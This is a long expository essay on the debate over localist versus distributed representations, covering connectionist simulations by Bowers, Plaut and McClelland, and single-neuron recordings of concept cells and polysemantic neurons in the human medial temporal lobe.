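In the late 1990s, distributed models dominated connectionist psychology. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, argued that researchers had underestimated localist models. In his view, a model is localist if it contains local representations, even if it also contains distributed ones. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, restates the definition. A model is localist for words if, for every familiar word, at least one unit responds more strongly to that word than to anything else. That unit may also respond weakly to similar words. A word may have several such units, so losing one need not erase the word.

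One of Page's main arguments concerns *catastrophic interference*. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums involving the number one and then on sums involving the number two. As it learned the new sums, it lost the old ones. A single output unit that adds up its weighted inputs shows why. Pattern A switches on inputs 1 and 2 and should produce an output of 1. Pattern B switches on inputs 2 and 3 and should produce −1. Starting from zero and changing all active connections equally, the unit learns A with the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Pattern B now produces 0.5, which is too high by 1.5, so learning subtracts 0.75 from each of the last two weights. This corrects the output for B but lowers the output for A from 1 to 0.25, because both patterns use input 2.

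If each pattern has its own unit, learning a new pattern changes only the connections of that pattern's unit. Learning can also be fast, because the network recruits an unused unit and sets its connections to match the current input, which may take only one exposure. Backpropagation has to proceed in small steps. It also sends error signals backwards through the connections, and Plaut and McClelland list this among the features of their models that do not match known physiology. In his reply to commentators, *Sticking to the manifesto*, Page claimed that localist models are insensitive to interference, learn by biologically plausible rules and explain more than distributed ones. If a unit stands for a word, a psychologist can see which words compete and why one wins. A trained distributed network may reproduce the same behaviour, but the psychologist then has to explain how the network works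 as well.

Defenders of distributed codes already had an answer to the interference argument. In the example, the weights 1, 0 and −1 give the correct output for both patterns. The unit reaches these weights if training alternates between A and B, and each round cuts the remaining error on A to a quarter. So the weights can store both patterns, and the interference comes from learning them one after the other instead of alternating between them. In 1995, McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly built a theory of *complementary learning systems* on this fact. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly in sparse patterns that barely overlap. It then reactivates them repeatedly, mixed in with older knowledge, so that the cortex can learn them slowly in overlapping patterns that support generalisation.

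In this theory, fast learning needs separate codes, as Page argued, but only the hippocampus uses them. Later work blurred this division. In 2012, Dharshan Kumaran and McClelland showed that sparse hippocampal codes can also support generalisation, through connections that feed activity back into the system. In 2013, McClelland argued that a distributed cortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows. Interference therefore rules out only a system that learns unrelated things quickly, one after another, in overlapping patterns, which leaves open whether the cortex is localist or distributed.

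Plaut and McClelland don't accept that single units need to be interpretable. They think it matters more that a model's patterns reproduce the similarities between the brain's patterns, so that things with similar patterns in one have similar patterns in the other. This is a reasonable goal for a theory of behaviour, but Page's argument was about explanation, and matching these similarities doesn't help explain how a particular network computes its output.

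### What counts as one thing

Bowers's 2009 defence of grandmother cells in *Psychological Review* took Page's side and added evidence from neuroscience. Plaut and McClelland replied in the same journal in 2010, beginning their argument about evidence by distinguishing activity from knowledge. Bowers had written that, on the distributed view, a pattern of activity codes knowledge. They answered that knowledge lies in the connection strengths, while activity is the network's response to the current input. Widespread activity can arise from local knowledge, as when TIME partly activates a whole group of words in the interactive activation model.

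Bowers had also denied that the letter units in that model represent words in a distributed way, arguing that if they did, the pattern over the letters should support the same functions as the word units above it. Plaut and McClelland object that no theory of activity requires this. The retina contains all the information needed to recognise an object, but it cannot recognise it alone. They say Bowers's claim makes sense only as a claim about knowledge.

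However, the recordings he cites measure activity, so they are weak support for it. The same objection applies to an estimate Plaut and McClelland cite, that a neuron in the human medial temporal lobe responds to 50 to 150 different objects, because it also describes activity. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) reports a test of this point. Bowers and his colleagues recorded from a localist reading model with units for about 30,000 words, and found that a word unit responded to about 50 different words. The unit for *dog* responded most strongly to *dog*, but also to *log*, *fog* and *jog*.

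So a count of 50 does not refute a local code. But the localist explanation depends on the fact that the 50 words in the model all look alike. If it is correct, the many things that activate a real neuron should resemble the one that activates it most, and should produce weaker responses. A neuron that responded equally strongly to several unrelated things would not fit this explanation.

Plaut and McClelland question what a local unit would stand for. They accept that McClelland's grandmother is one entity, but ask about a tulip in the vase on his dining table and a piece of toast that Bowers ate one morning. Bowers had never seen that toast before, so he must have recognised it through his experience of other toast. Local units therefore have to stand for classes of things, as the unit for *time* stands for every printed instance of the word. But classes can be divided again and again,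 as toast can by its bread, how brown it is and whether it has butter or Marmite on it. Wherever the localist stops adding units, some distinction that matters in some situations will have no unit.

A localist could instead store every piece of toast in a separate unit and recognise a new piece by its similarity to all of them. Plaut and McClelland think this gives up the localist position, since the knowledge now lies in the connections of many units. They argue that a distributed code avoids the problem because similar pieces of toast have overlapping patterns, and experience adjusts the overlap according to which differences matter.

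In his 2010 answer, which he quotes in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers says the hypothesis covers only familiar things. McClelland needs a unit for a specific tulip only if he can tell it apart from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and the flower's specific look may come from all the neurons active at earlier stages of vision.

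This restriction answers the objection that there are too many objects for the available neurons. It is also principled, because the word units in a reading model stand only for words in the model's vocabulary. It deals less well with the endless subdivision of classes. Bowers can tell buttered toast from dry toast, so by his own criterion buttered toast should have a unit, and so should every other variety he can identify. If he instead represents it with a toast unit and a butter unit together, its representation is distributed, as it already is in his explanation of how one tulip looks.

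Plaut and McClelland's last step is also weaker than it looks, because a code is local only relative to a set of entities. A model with one unit per remembered piece of toast can correctly be called local for remembered pieces and distributed for new ones, just as the interactive activation model is local for *gave* and distributed for *mave*. Coltheart disputed even the starting point in a comment on Bowers's post, objecting that a particular grandmother is an individual, not a category, so a theory of category cells is not a theory of grandmother cells.

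Researchers still dispute which classes, if any, have units that hold most of the knowledge about them. This is an empirical question, which arguments about toast cannot settle.

### Networks that hold several words at once

Bowers made a more direct challenge to parallel distributed processing (PDP), the school of connectionism that Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton helped to found. In 2009 he wrote that if PDP networks turned out to learn sparse or local codes, one of the school's core assumptions would be false. Plaut and McClelland replied that PDP makes no such assumption and lets the learning process determine the code. They expect dense activity in tasks where similar inputs need similar outputs, such as pronouncing words, and sparser activity in tasks where similar inputs need different outputs, such as recognising words or faces.

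Bowers and three colleagues then recorded from the hidden units of such networks as a neurophysiologist records from neurons. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), they trained a network to keep several words active at once. The network learned units that responded to single letters or single words, including one that responded only to *cot*, and it learned more such units when it had to keep more words active. Bowers and his colleagues argued that selective units avoid the superposition catastrophe, in which overlapping patterns become ambiguous when added together.

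In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) studied whether such networks could also recall new words. They adapted Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut's 2006 model of short-term memory. Its 30 input units stood for ten initial consonants, ten vowels and ten final consonants, and each word activated one unit of each kind, which gives 1,000 possible words. The 200 hidden units received the current word and their own previous activity, so they could retain earlier words as new ones arrived. The network then had to reproduce the list of words in order on 30 output units.

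The researchers trained the network on lists of one to nine words from a vocabulary of either 30 or 300, until it could recall half of all lists of six familiar words. This took 3 million trials with the small vocabulary and 15 million with the large one. For comparison, they also trained the same network on one word at a time from each vocabulary.

They measured each unit's selectivity for a letter by the gap between its responses to words with the letter and words without it. If the weakest response to any word containing *k* is 0.8 and the strongest response to any other word is 0.1, the score is 0.7. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means the unit is less active when the letter is present. The measure is strict, since a single exception among the 1,000 words can sharply lower a unit's score.

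| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Units with a score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | 0 |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | close to total failure | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

The figures for single words were taken after a million trials. In five repetitions, only training on lists from the large vocabulary produced selective units, with an average of 12.4 units scoring above 0.5.

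Bowers and colleagues explain the pattern by how the network resolves ambiguous mixtures of words. With 30 words, it can resolve a mixture by producing the most likely familiar words, and this bias makes it fail on new ones. The small vocabulary alone does not explain the failure, since the network could recall most new words after learning the same 30 words one at a time. With 300 words, too many combinations fit the same mixture for this method to work, so the network develops units for letters, which it can also use for new words.

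Bowers and colleagues checked the explanation against older models. They rebuilt a network that Botvinick and Plaut had trained on 999 of 1,000 syllables, and which could recall lists containing the missing syllable. In the rebuilt network, 18 of the 75 hidden units scored above 0.5. An earlier network that failed on new letters had no units scoring above 0.5.

The two codes were similarly sparse. After list training, a word strongly activated about 20% of the hidden units with the small vocabulary and 14% with the large one. Most units were unselective in every condition, so even the network with letter units had a mixed code.

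It is less clear that the network depends on the selective units to recall words. Bowers and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested the network on single words. On average, removing a unit that came on for a letter caused errors on 25% of the words with that letter, and on almost none of the others. But a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to the size of this effect. Removing a unit for *i* with a score of 0.99 caused no errors, while removing another with a score of 0.42 caused errors on every word with an *i*. The only unit for *x* had a score of 0.86, and the network recalled words with *x* perfectly without it. The figures for all 29 units give an average error rate of 16% on the relevant words after removing a unit with a score of 0.5 or more, compared with 33% after removing a less selective one. Duplicate units for the same letter explain some of these results, but not the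 one for *x*. Some of the most selective units therefore did not code for their letters by the standard that Plaut and McClelland attribute to Bowers.

These tests also used single words, although the selective units are supposed to help the network hold several words at once. The evidence that these units make the network good at recalling lists of new words is therefore a correlation across training conditions.

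The 2014 simulations count against the objection that the hidden units merely copied the input, which already had one unit per letter. In those simulations, the number of selective units rose when the input patterns were denser and overlapped more. A better objection is that distributed codes can hold several items at once if there are enough units, as in the symbol memory that Rosenfeld and Touretzky analysed. Bowers and colleagues themselves mention models that use distributed patterns for lists and avoid the problem by storing the items in the connections. They also suggest that a network could activate the items in rapid alternation, although they knew of no such model for recalling lists in order. Selective units are therefore one solution, learned by this kind of network with this kind of training.

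### When selective units appear

Selective units can also emerge under conditions other than holding several things at once. Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, trained simple networks on one item at a time, with arbitrary outputs. Local codes might be expected here because similar inputs may need completely different outputs, so the network benefits from keeping its internal patterns apart. In their first simulation, a network learned up to 1,000 random pairs of patterns. No unit reached a selectivity of 0.3 in any of 36 combinations of input density, hidden-layer size and number of pairs, or when the network had to assign 500 patterns to 50 categories.

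Photographs produced a different result. The network received 400 pictures of faces, ten of each person, through 1,665 input units encoding pixel brightness. None of the 500 hidden units became selective when each picture had its own output, but an average of six units responded selectively to one person when all ten pictures of a person shared an output. Vankov and Bowers admit that they have no good explanation for the difference. The results with random patterns are a problem for a simple version of the argument from arbitrary mappings, but not for Plaut and McClelland's prediction, which concerns sparser activity rather than fully local codes.

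For artificial networks in general, the most useful comparison is between the two networks that learned 300 words. They had the same units, learning algorithm and vocabulary, but the one that learned single words had no selective units, while the one that learned lists had 14. Because the difference in task produced this result, a researcher can learn something about what the training demanded from the presence or absence of selective units, but not whether neural networks are localist or distributed by nature.

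The number of hidden units also matters. The list network had 200 hidden units and only 30 letters to represent, so it had more than enough for one unit per letter. To test whether difficulty alone produces selective units, Bowers and colleagues also trained networks with fewer hidden units on single words. The smallest, with ten, needed 10 million trials, recalled 84% of new words and had no selective units. Ten units were too few to give each of the 30 letters its own unit, and only three letters were present at a time. Later researchers found superposition in small networks under similar conditions, with more features than units and few features active at once. Bowers and colleagues did not look for a direction for each letter in the ten-unit network, so we don't know whether it used superposition in this sense.

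## The Jennifer Aniston neuron and other concept cells

Researchers found the best-known candidates for grandmother cells by recording from neurons in people's brains. A recording session may allow only half an hour and a hundred pictures, so researchers can't test a neuron as thoroughly as a modeller can test a hidden unit, which can be tried on every word in a network's vocabulary. The candidate cells lie in the medial temporal lobe (MTL), a region on the inner side of the temporal lobe that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. People need the MTL to form new memories.

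### The 2005 recordings

For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight patients whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, and clinical needs alone determined their placement. Each electrode had nine fine wires at its tip, eight to record the spikes of nearby neurons and one to serve as a reference.

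A single wire often picks up several neurons, and researchers separate them by the shapes of their spikes. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe a wire that recorded 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. One neuron produced only 1% of these spikes but responded selectively to a picture of the Taj Mahal, and the response was invisible until they had sorted the spikes. When researchers cannot tell the spikes of several neurons apart, they count the group as one "multi-unit".

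The 2005 experiment had two stages. In the screening session, a patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to say whether it showed a human face. The researchers then quickly looked for pictures that had made any unit respond. In the test session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing in those pictures, on average 89 pictures of 14 people or things. A unit counted as responsive to a picture if it typically fired at least two spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and this exceeded its average baseline by five standard deviations.

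The most famous unit was in the left hippocampus. Of 87 pictures, it responded to all seven that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It averaged about five spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after these pictures appeared, compared with 0.02 in the 700 milliseconds before a picture. It did not respond to pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her dressed as Catwoman, and to a drawing of her and her written name. It did not respond to other women dressed as Catwoman. A multi-unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House, so the response appeared to depend on what the patient thought the picture showed.

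The researchers measured this invariance by comparing a unit's responses to pictures of one person with its responses to all other pictures. Their score is equivalent to the probability that a random picture of that person produces more spikes than a random other picture, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A unit counted as invariant if its score was higher than the scores for 99 equally large sets of randomly chosen pictures.

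| Result | Units |
|---|---|
| Recorded | 993 (343 single units, 650 multi-units) |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 |
| Invariant for a person or thing | 51 |
| Invariant for two people or things | 8 of the 51 |
| Responded to a person or thing and to its written name | 8 of the 132 |

Of the 51 invariant units, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods. They made up 39% of the responsive units but only 5% of all units recorded. Chance cannot explain this many, since only about one unit in a hundred should pass the invariance test by luck.

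Rey and colleagues report that, in a later study, such neurons also responded when a synthesised voice spoke the person's name. According to the science writer Carl Zimmer, some responded to the researchers, whom the patients had met only a day or two earlier. Researchers now call these neurons *concept cells* because they appear to respond to what a stimulus means rather than how it looks or sounds.

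### What a hundred pictures can show

Suppose a person can recognise 20,000 different things and a neuron responds to 108 of them, or 0.54%. An experimenter shows the person 88 of the 20,000, chosen at random. The neuron has about a 62% chance (0.9946<sup>88</sup>) of responding to none of them, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one, and an 8% chance of responding to two or more. So if it responds at all, it will probably seem to respond to only one thing. The table repeats the calculation for other neurons and for a larger test.

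| Things the neuron responds to | Chance of any response among 88 things | If it responds, chance of exactly one among 88 | If it responds, chance of exactly one among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 46 | 18% | 90% | 25% |
| 108 | 38% | 78% | 2.2% |
| 200 | 59% | 63% | 0.04% |

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, worked in the opposite direction in 2006, from the recorded responses to the share of things that a neuron responds to. They call this share *a*. Before looking at the data, they treat every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a neuron responds to *s* of *S* pictures, Bayes' rule then gives *a* a probability density proportional to

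*a*<sup>*s*</sup>(1 − *a*)<sup>*S*−*s*</sup>.

For one response to 100 pictures, this curve peaks at 1% but has a mean of about 2%. For no responses, it peaks at zero, but its mean is still about 1%. One unresponsive neuron is therefore weak evidence that *a* is small, but many neurons that all fail to respond to the same pictures are strong evidence. So Waydo and colleagues calculated a single curve for each recording session, using the number of neurons that responded to any picture and the number of pictures that made any neuron respond. They averaged the curves for 34 sessions with 11 patients and 1,425 units.

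With the response threshold of the 2005 study, the averaged curve peaked at 0.23% and had a mean of 0.54%. With a looser threshold of three standard deviations, the peak rose to 0.70% and the mean to 1.2%. Waydo and colleagues concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

They used two further assumptions to convert these percentages into numbers of neurons and objects. If the MTL has about a billion neurons, a typical picture activates about five million of them at 0.54% and just over two million at 0.23%. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 of them at 0.54%. Plaut and McClelland cite two million neurons alongside 50 to 150 objects, but these figures come from different values of *a*. At 0.23%, a neuron would respond to roughly 23 to 69 objects.

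The method assumes that all neurons have the same *a*, and the data do not fit this well. With *a* at 0.54%, the model predicts that about 16 units will respond to about 18 pictures in an average session. The actual averages were 8 units and 16 pictures, so the responses were concentrated in fewer neurons than expected. Waydo and colleagues emphasise that the model also predicts how often two neurons respond to the same picture, and they consider the agreement good. Even so, the figure of 50 to 150 objects is better read as an average over neurons that may differ greatly.

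The estimate could also be biased in either direction. Some of the recorded neurons may not represent objects at all, which would make *a* too low for those that do. Leaving out half of the unresponsive neurons raised the mean from 0.54% to 0.9%. But the patients saw things they knew well, which may evoke more responses than less familiar things, and the electrodes miss neurons that stay silent throughout a session.

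### Could each neuron still stand for one thing?

In his 2009 defence of grandmother cells, Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all be of the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that *a* is the share of distinct things that a neuron responds to. If each neuron responded to one thing out of *U*, *a* would equal 1/*U*. With *a* at 0.2%, *U* would be 500, and a higher *a* would make it smaller, but people recognise far more than 500 things.

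This argument assumes that the neurons cover everything a person can recognise. Waydo and colleagues mention another possibility, that the neurons signal whether something is familiar or was seen recently. A neuron might then respond to only one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking. In that case, 500 is a plausible number. But a grandmother cell should stand for the same person for years, so a neuron whose assignment changes with recent experience is a poor candidate.

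Thorpe thinks that researchers find these cells too easily for each to stand for only one thing. If each neuron stood for one of 20,000 things, a screening session with 94 pictures would show the thing it stood for in only 0.47% of cases. That would be one or two of the 343 single units that Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005, but they found 64 that responded, 30 of them invariant. The choice of pictures explains part of the gap, because MTL neurons respond preferentially to things that matter to the person. To explain all 30 invariant units this way, the things shown would need nearly twenty times as many neurons as they would get if every thing had an equal share.

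Silent neurons make the argument less decisive. Waydo and colleagues cite an estimate that a four-wire electrode in one part of the hippocampus has 120 to 140 neurons within reach, although researchers typically identify only one to five. If there were 40 neurons within reach for each single unit in the 2005 study, and each neuron fired only for its own thing, about 64 neurons would be expected to respond, which is the number actually found. The ratio of 40 is only illustrative, but it shows that the hit rate alone cannot rule out neurons with the near-zero spontaneous firing that Thorpe attributes to grandmother cells.

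Neurons that respond to two things are more direct evidence, but the 2005 study found few. Two of 30 single units were invariant for two things. Six multi-units were too, but their two responses may have come from different neurons.

### Co-stars and learned associations

When a concept cell responds to two things, they are often related. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) reports that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. Another neuron responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda from *Star Wars*. Four weeks before Prince William and Kate Middleton's wedding, Rey and colleagues recorded a neuron that responded to each of them and to the couple together.

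Kubska and Kamiński suggest that the Aniston neuron probably represented *Friends*. It would then still represent a single concept, the series rather than the actress. But a neuron for *Friends* should also respond to the other four leading actors and to the title of the series. Without such predictions, the explanation is too easy, because almost any two things share some concept. The 2005 study also describes a neuron that responded to Bill Clinton, and Barwich points out that it did not respond to other American presidents. This is evidence against a neuron for presidents, but it is compatible with many narrower concepts.

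Alternatively, each actress may have her own group of neurons, and the two groups may overlap because the patient associates the actresses with each other. An experiment by Matias Ison and colleagues, which Kubska and Kamiński describe, supports this account. The researchers found neurons that responded to one picture but not another, such as a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston but not the Eiffel Tower. They then showed the patient a composite picture of Aniston at the tower. After several presentations, the neuron also responded to the tower alone. The patient had no earlier concept that covered both, so the experiment seems to have created the overlap.

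A third, localist explanation is that the neuron codes only for Aniston, and that Kudrow activates it by association, much as the word *blur* activates the unit for *blue* in the interactive activation model. If so, the neuron should respond more weakly to Kudrow than to Aniston, and losing it should damage the patient's knowledge of Aniston but not of Kudrow. Recordings can test the first prediction, but researchers cannot remove selected neurons from a patient to test the second.

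These examples also don't show whether all the things that activate a neuron are related. A neuron that responds to 108 of 20,000 things would respond, on average, to only about 0.5 of the 94 pictures in a screening session. The other things it responds to could all be people and places connected with Aniston, or they could fall into several unrelated groups. Recordings made while patients listen to stories can answer this question better, because a story mentions many more things.

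### Grandmother cells, sparse codes or a failed idea

Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the grandmother-cell interpretation in their original article because some units responded to more than one person or thing, and the sessions tested only a tiny fraction of possible stimuli. They also argued, as Thorpe does, that finding pictures that activate a cell so quickly suggests that each cell represents more than one thing. But they rejected a fully distributed code too, since most MTL neurons did not respond to most of the pictures. They called the code sparse and *explicit*, meaning that a very small number of neurons is in principle enough to tell reliably whether a particular person is present.

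Bowers could reply with his distinction between responding to many things and coding for one. But the words that activated a unit in his localist model looked alike, whereas Kudrow and the Eiffel Tower don't look like Aniston. To apply his defence to concept cells, he would have to appeal to association instead of visual similarity, and association is harder to measure independently.

In a 2020 reply to Barwich, Roy argued that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same thing, because both are selective, represent a complex concept and respond to it through several senses. He added that a neuron whose activity has meaning on its own cannot, by definition, be part of a population code. The semi-local code for coloured shapes is a counterexample, because its unit for red has a clear meaning but is only part of the pattern for a red circle. Roy also cites an estimate that 40% of MTL cells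 are abstract. In the 2005 data, a similar figure, 39%, applies only to the responsive units.

Barwich considers grandmother cells a failed idea, and thinks saying so explicitly helps researchers look for other mechanisms. In her account, the idea grew out of a picture of vision in which each stage combines simpler signals into more complex ones, until a single cell represents a person. She thinks associative learning explains concept cells better. As evidence, she describes pictures that blended Bill Clinton's face with George Bush's. The neurons' responses depended on who the patients reported seeing, not how similar the picture was to each man. Roy objects that grandmother cells were always supposed to combine several senses, which also requires learned associations. This is a fair objection to her contrast between grandmother cells and concept cells, but it doesn't show that each neuron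 represents one thing.

Part of the dispute is about words, since Roy's broad definition of a grandmother cell covers much that Quian Quiroga would call a concept cell. The more substantial part is about what these neurons do. Plaut and McClelland point out that Bowers's hypothesis concerns the visual recognition of faces, words and objects, so neurons in the hippocampus are not direct evidence for or against it. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost the MTL on both sides can generally still perceive pictures. Such patients also often keep their old memories but struggle to form new ones. A patient who lost every Aniston neuron in the MTL would therefore probably still know who Aniston is. That knowledge must lie at least partly elsewhere, so these neurons do not code for her in the sense that Plaut and McClelland attribute to Bowers.

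This evidence fits the proposal by Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, that MTL neurons mostly represent a person's identity without sensory detail, while the neocortex represents what the person looks and sounds like. On this view, a full memory needs both kinds of representation.

### Pronouns, stories and questions

If concept cells represent who or what is meant, they should also respond to a pronoun that refers to that person or thing. Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues (2024), in *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, tested this while patients read. Cells selective for a particular noun became active again when a pronoun referred back to that noun. Because "she" can refer to a different person in each sentence, the word's form alone cannot explain the response. The result extends the evidence for invariance, but it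 doesn't show how many other nouns would activate the same cell.

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*, tested whether neurons' responses to a person or place depend on context by using two different stories about the same person or place. Context did not change the responses of 97% of the neurons while patients learned the stories, or of any of them during recall. Quian Quiroga, in *Evidence of a completely different coding of memories in humans*, proposes that a memory of meeting someone combines a group of neurons for that person, which is the same in every context, with other groups for things such as the place. In a press release from Hospital del Mar, whose research institute he works at, he suggests that this independence from context could be one of the foundations of human intelligence,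 though the experiment with the two stories did not test that claim.

In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) studied context with a larger sample of 3,109 MTL neurons in 16 patients. Each trial began with one of five questions, such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?". The patient then saw two of four pictures, one after the other, and chose the one that best answered the question. The researchers tested whether each neuron's firing during the pictures depended on the picture, the question or a particular combination of the two. By chance, only about three neurons should have passed each test.

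| Firing depended on | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 597 | Fired for a biscuit after any question |
| The question | 200 | Fired for any picture after "Older?" |
| A particular combination | 50 | Fired for a train only after "Brighter image?" |

The groups overlap, but 88% of the neurons that distinguished the pictures showed no effect of the question (79% in the hippocampus). The number of picture neurons does not show how common they are, because the researchers had chosen the four pictures in a screening session for triggering selective responses. The strict statistical threshold could also have hidden small effects of context. Bausch and colleagues therefore compared average effect sizes across all neurons with those in shuffled data. The effect was 0.114 for the picture, 0.059 for the question and 0.036 for their combination, compared with 0.034 for each in the shuffled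 data. Neurons for specific combinations exist, but they contribute little overall.

Nine kinds of neuron can represent 20 combinations of picture and question by composition, as in the semi-local code. Coding pictures and questions separately also lets a readout trained on some pictures work on others. Bausch and colleagues pooled the question neurons from all patients, trained a linear readout to identify the question during some pictures, and tested it on others. It was right 76% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Within single sessions, readouts that used all recorded neurons were right only 23% to 30% of the time, depending on the question, so the 76% applies to the pooled neurons and not to what the experimenters could read from one patient.

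The two groups of neurons may also learn to work together. In the entorhinal cortex, which supplies input to the hippocampus, neurons for pictures tended to fire about 40 milliseconds before neurons for questions in the hippocampus. This pattern was absent before the experiment, appeared during it and persisted afterwards. It could link an item to its context without a dedicated neuron for the pair. The finding comes from 40 pairs of neurons in six sessions, and only three of those sessions showed the pattern on their own.

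Both studies suggest that context has little effect on how most concept cells respond. "Context" meant a story in one study and a task question in the other, and neither study varied all the circumstances in which someone might think of a person. Bausch and colleagues used only four pictures per session, which suits a study of context but cannot show how many things a neuron responds to.

### Testing artificial units

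The sampling problem also affects artificial units, although researchers can test them on far more inputs. If a unit responds to exactly one of 88 randomly chosen inputs, it could, at the 95% confidence level, respond to up to about 5.3% of all inputs, which is more than a thousand in a collection of 20,000. With a single response, the limit is roughly 4.7 divided by the number of inputs tested, so testing a million inputs lowers it to about five in a million. But a feature that occurs once in ten million inputs has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in such a test.

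The 2005 study tested the neuron's invariance with new pictures of Aniston and its selectivity with pictures of other things. Interpretability researchers often start with the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, which resembles a screening session. If they then test only variations on those inputs, they may correctly find that a unit responds to a person in photographs, drawings and writing, as some units do in CLIP, a network that links images with text. But they will not know whether it also responds to something unrelated. To find out, they need inputs chosen without regard to their first guess, including some that activate the unit only moderately.

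## Hippocampal neurons that respond to many unrelated words

For *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2026), Yan, Hayden and their colleagues recorded from 498 hippocampal neurons while 15 epilepsy patients listened to six stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. The stories lasted 47 minutes and contained 7,346 words, none of them chosen with a particular neuron in mind. The researchers concluded that each neuron responds to several unrelated words, and borrowed the term "polysemantic" from research on artificial networks. They also took this as support for the idea that the brain uses superposition.

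The work is a preprint, but other results agree with it. *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus* (Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, had already reported neurons selective for words from several unrelated categories. TecnoAndroid's *Cervello come ChatGPT* describes a study of 356 hippocampal neurons in ten patients, in which a single neuron responded to words as different as "remember" and "do". On average, 37 neurons responded to each word, or about 10% of those recorded. If the test used the usual 5% threshold without correction, about 18 of the 37 would be chance results. That would leave about 5% of the recorded neurons, which is still about ten times the share that Waydo and colleagues estimated from pictures.

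### From spikes to a map of words

Yan, Hayden and their colleagues used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to represent each noun in the stories. The model turns a word in its context into a long list of numbers, an *embedding*, and words with similar uses get similar lists. The researchers reduced each embedding to the 100 dimensions along which the embeddings vary most. For each neuron, they fitted 100 weights so that the weighted sum of a noun's 100 numbers predicted how strongly the neuron fired. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and tested the predictions on words left out of the fitting.

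Once a neuron has its weights, the model can predict its response to any noun. The researchers did this for 50,000 nouns and plotted the results on flat maps using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar words close together. The maps showed several separate clusters of nouns with high predicted firing, which the researchers call *modes*. The modes were more evenly spaced than expected by chance and lay in all directions from the centre. They did not form the hexagonal pattern of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves.

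The stories contained only 7,346 words, so at least 85% of the nouns on each map are words that the patient never heard. The map also makes the tuning look more complicated than the model allows. A weighted sum increases in only one direction through the 100-dimensional space, so the predicted response cannot have several separate peaks there. The separate modes appear when t-SNE flattens the space. If a neuron's weights happened to measure loudness, its preferred nouns might include *thunder*, *trumpet*, *toddler* and *jackhammer*. A map would place these among weather, instruments, people and tools, so the neuron would have four modes even though it responds to one property.

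Yan and Hayden recognise that their method might favour distributed codes, because ridge regression shrinks weights without setting them to zero. They repeated the analysis after decomposing the embeddings differently and using a regression that sets most unhelpful weights to exactly zero, and report that none of the results changed. This addresses the concern about many small weights, but a weighted sum with fewer nonzero weights still increases in only one direction, so the control doesn't show that a neuron has several peaks.

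### Do a neuron's words have anything in common?

The researchers also divided the population's activity into 13 *modules*, each a different weighting of all the neurons, and looked at the words that scored highest in each. They compared the average distance in meaning between these words with the distance between randomly chosen words. To measure distance, they used embeddings from another model, fastText, which gives a word the same embedding in every context.

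| Top words in the module | Modules |
|---|---|
| More similar in meaning than chance | 1 |
| No different from chance | 8 |
| Less similar in meaning than chance | 4 |

Noise could explain the eight modules at chance, because words picked by noise are a random sample. It is a less likely explanation for the four dispersed modules. If each of 13 independent modules had a 5% chance of seeming dispersed by luck, four or more would do so only about 0.3% of the time. But each module weights the whole population of neurons, so its words need not be the preferred words of any single neuron.

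In a separate test of single neurons, the researchers took the nouns for which each neuron fired most, varying the number from 10 to 100, and measured how far apart they were in GPT-2's embedding space. Across the population, these nouns were farther apart than random nouns, however many were used. This is the most surprising result in the preprint, because the top nouns for a neuron with no preference should be about as far apart as random ones.

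However, random nouns may be too weak a baseline. If the firing rates come from the encoding model, even meaningless weights will select nouns with extreme embeddings, and these may lie further apart than typical ones. Repeating the whole procedure with spikes shifted in time relative to the words would show how much spread the method itself creates.

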